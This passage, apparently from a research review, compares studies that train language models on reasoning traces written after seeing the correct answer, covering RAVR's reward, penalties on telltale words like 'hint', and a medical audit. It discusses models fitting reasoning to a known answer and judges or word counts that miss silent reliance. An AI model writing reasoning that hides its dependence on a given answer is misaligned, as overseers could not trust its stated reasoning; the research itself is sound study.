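Lin and colleagues checked whether rationalisations of hard questions are sound. They took 50 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had failed eight times each from CrossThink-QA, a general reasoning dataset. They gave the model the answer to each question and asked for a first-person monologue that reads as if the writer were seeing the question for the first time and didn't know the answer. GPT-5 then judged whether each monologue reasoned correctly and whether it showed signs of relying on the answer. More than half passed both checks.

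In the published example, the question is which renewable source has the highest capacity factor (actual output as a share of the maximum), and the answer is geothermal. Without the answer, the model estimated 80–90% for hydroelectric plants and 50–60% for geothermal, and chose hydroelectric. With the answer, it estimated 40–60% for hydroelectric and above 60–70% for geothermal. GPT-5 found no sign that the model had relied on the answer. Lin and colleagues say the new figures are more accurate. Seeing the answer may have helped the model recall them, or the model may equally have adjusted them to fit. A judge that reads only the monologue can't tell which happened, because it is instructed to look for obvious signs of the answer, such as the model admitting that it knows it.

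If the figures are right, the monologue is good training data either way. But a model might fit false figures to a true answer, and this check would catch that only if the judge knew the facts. The result is still encouraging for questions with no other source of traces. With 50 questions, though, the true pass rate could plausibly differ from the observed rate by ten points or more.

RAVR trains on such monologues with a reward of

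R(z) = max(0, log p(y | x, z) − average over z′ of log p(y | x, z′))

where the traces z′ are ones that the model writes without the answer. The log-likelihoods are averages per token. If the answer scores −0.2 after a monologue and −1.5 after a typical unaided trace, the reward is 1.3. Once unaided traces average −0.1, the same monologue earns nothing. A second term penalises the divergence between the model's predictions with the answer and without it. This pulls the unaided model towards the monologues and also stops the monologues from drifting into text that the unaided model would never write. It is close in spirit to the divergence that Cetin and colleagues use to train their teachers.

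Qwen3-1.7B trained this way on CrossThink-QA scored 40.9% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 35.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The overall advantage was modest, with averages of 44.8% and 43.5% over six tests. Without the reward for useful monologues, the method did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. Without the instruction to write a first-person monologue, training often became unstable. Dropping the practice on questions without answers also hurt performance, especially in mathematics.

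Lin and colleagues monitored leaking during training by counting responses that contained the words "reference answer". These responses became rarer when the prompt included the answer and never appeared when it didn't. The count does not detect traces that use the answer silently.

### Penalising words that mention the hint

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, tried a penalty on mentions of this kind. Their models booked travel and handled customer requests by calling software tools. During training, but not at test time, a model had access to information from a stronger model's successful run, such as the sequence of tools it had called. A few words that referred to this information, such as "hint", were far more likely when the model had access to it, so the researchers penalised their frequency. They kept the penalty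 in their final experiments, but found that it made little difference to performance.

This is evidence against penalizing telltale words more than against leak penalties in general. A model can follow a list of tool calls without using the word "hint", and may still reason well when it does use the word. The hidden information also wasn't an answer in the usual sense, since a model given the list still had to choose the right arguments or react to what a customer said.

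In the same experiments, models that learned from traces written with the extra information generally performed worse at the end of training if their predictions with and without that information diverged more at the start. The researchers also varied the strength of a penalty on this divergence, and a positive penalty was important for the best result in 17 of 21 configurations. Both findings fit the argument about distributions, because performance seems to depend on the overall distance from what the student would write rather than on a handful of revealing words.

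### A medical audit with the opposite pattern

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B on 20,356 traces that a DeepSeek model wrote for four-option medical exam questions. The DeepSeek model first answered unaided. When it couldn't produce enough correct traces, it was shown the correct option and wrote the rest. It wrote 870 of the traces (4.3%) this way.

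Training raised accuracy from 74.7% to 84.1% when the final answer was chosen by a vote over 64 of the model's answers. It also raised the share of reasoning steps with factual errors by an average of 16.1 percentage points per question, according to a model judge that assessed each step separately. Two clinical experts who labelled 450 steps without knowing their origin found increases of about 13 points.

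The researchers then retrained the model without the 870 answer-shown traces, which were 4.3% of the total. On a set of 500 questions, the increase in errors fell by about a quarter, from 16.0 points to 11.8. The comparison doesn't isolate leaking, because the DeepSeek model wrote those traces for the questions it found hardest, so removing them also removed difficult material. Results from a weaker teacher also make it harder to attribute the errors to leaking. It produced a larger share of answer-shown traces, 11.0%, yet its student's errors rose by only about half as much.

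Jiang and colleagues suspected that the trained model might be choosing an answer first and justifying it afterwards. To test this, they cut its reasoning off after each step, added the words "The answer is", and read the probabilities of the four options. If the model had settled on an answer early, its eventual choice should have been likely from the start and stayed that way. The averages before and after training were:

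| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the eventual answer before any reasoning | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Step at which the model settled on its answer | 1.35 | 1.69 |
| Lowest probability of that answer during the reasoning | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Share of steps that correct or backtrack | 6.8% | 8.2% |

All four changes point away from answer-first reasoning. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that students of answer-shown traces become more answer-first, because almost 96% of the medical traces came from a writer who hadn't seen the answer, so the model had little to learn the habit from. The test compared the model before and after training but included no student trained without the answer-shown traces, so it can't isolate their effect. It also measured commitment, whereas Lee and colleagues measured where the answer appears in the text. A model can be nearly certain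 of an answer without having written it, or write one down early and then abandon it.

Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice tests, but they measured only accuracy there. In the medical study, accuracy rose while the reasoning got worse, so an unchanged score on such a test doesn't rule out harm from the traces.

### What could reconcile the results

Some of the conflict comes from different baselines. Training on answer-shown traces improved DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 79.6% to 82.4%, but training on answer-blind traces raised the same model to 89.7%. Zhou and colleagues report gains over reinforcement learning alone and over expert solutions, on problems that have almost no correct answer-blind traces.

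Problem difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues also followed the STaR recipe, adding rationalisations only for problems that the model had failed. Although these additions covered new problems, accuracy was 4.0 points lower for Qwen3-8B and 1.5 points lower for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B than after training on the answer-blind traces alone. Both models already scored above 90% on the test without the additions, so they had little room to improve. A 3-billion-parameter model that solves almost none of the level 5 problems has much more room, and its habit of searching for answers is less established, so training can do less damage to it.

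The studies differ in several other ways, and each controlled for only some of them:

| Study | What it varied | What it held fixed | What remained mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, main test | Answer shown, with a request to reach it | Writer, problems, correctness, training settings, and length in a separate run | Nothing major, but it covers only problems solved unaided |
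| Lee and colleagues, failed problems | Adding rationalisations | Model and answer-blind traces | Leaking, problem difficulty and amount of data |
| Zhou and colleagues | Source of the supervised traces | Starting model and problems | Leaking, style and correctness of the traces |
| Lin and colleagues | Training method | Starting model and data | Monologues, reward and divergence penalty, apart from the ablations |
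| Penaloza and colleagues | Penalty on telltale words | Tasks and models | Mentioning the information and relying on it |
| Jiang and colleagues | Removing answer-shown traces | Student and training settings | Leaking and question difficulty |

Prompts and filtering explain some of the difference. The harmful traces were generated by asking for reasoning that arrives at a given answer, and the only filter was a check that they reached it. Lin and colleagues asked for reasoning that reads like a discovery, which is closer to the derive-first instruction, and gave no reward to a monologue that helped less than the model's unaided traces. This reward would not exclude a monologue that copies the answer, so their method relies on the instruction and the divergence penalty to prevent copying.

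The training method probably also matters. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of traces raises the probability of every token in them, including the line that gives the answer away, and doesn't test whether the habit works on a question without a known answer. Reinforcement learning does test this, because the model makes its own attempts from the question alone, and a premature guess that turns out wrong lowers the probability of the attempt that contained it. ExPO adds rationalisations to this process with a small weight. When Zhou and colleagues raised the weight from 0.04 to 0.5, performance fell, which they attribute to relying too much on imperfect explanations. Their preference training worked better with explanations rewritten as the model changed than with a fixed set written at the start, raising the share of MATH problems that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved from 54.3% to 60.4%.

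In one of Penaloza and colleagues' methods, the model writes its traces without the extra information, and a copy that can see the information only grades each token. A large divergence between the two did not necessarily hurt, and the most detailed information usually worked best. This is a further hint that the danger lies in imitating text that depends on a hidden answer, because the model never directly imitates such text in this method. It isn't a clean test, since the methods differ in other respects too. A clean test would use the same leaking traces for plain fine-tuning and, separately, as a supplement to reinforcement learning, on problems the model can't yet solve.
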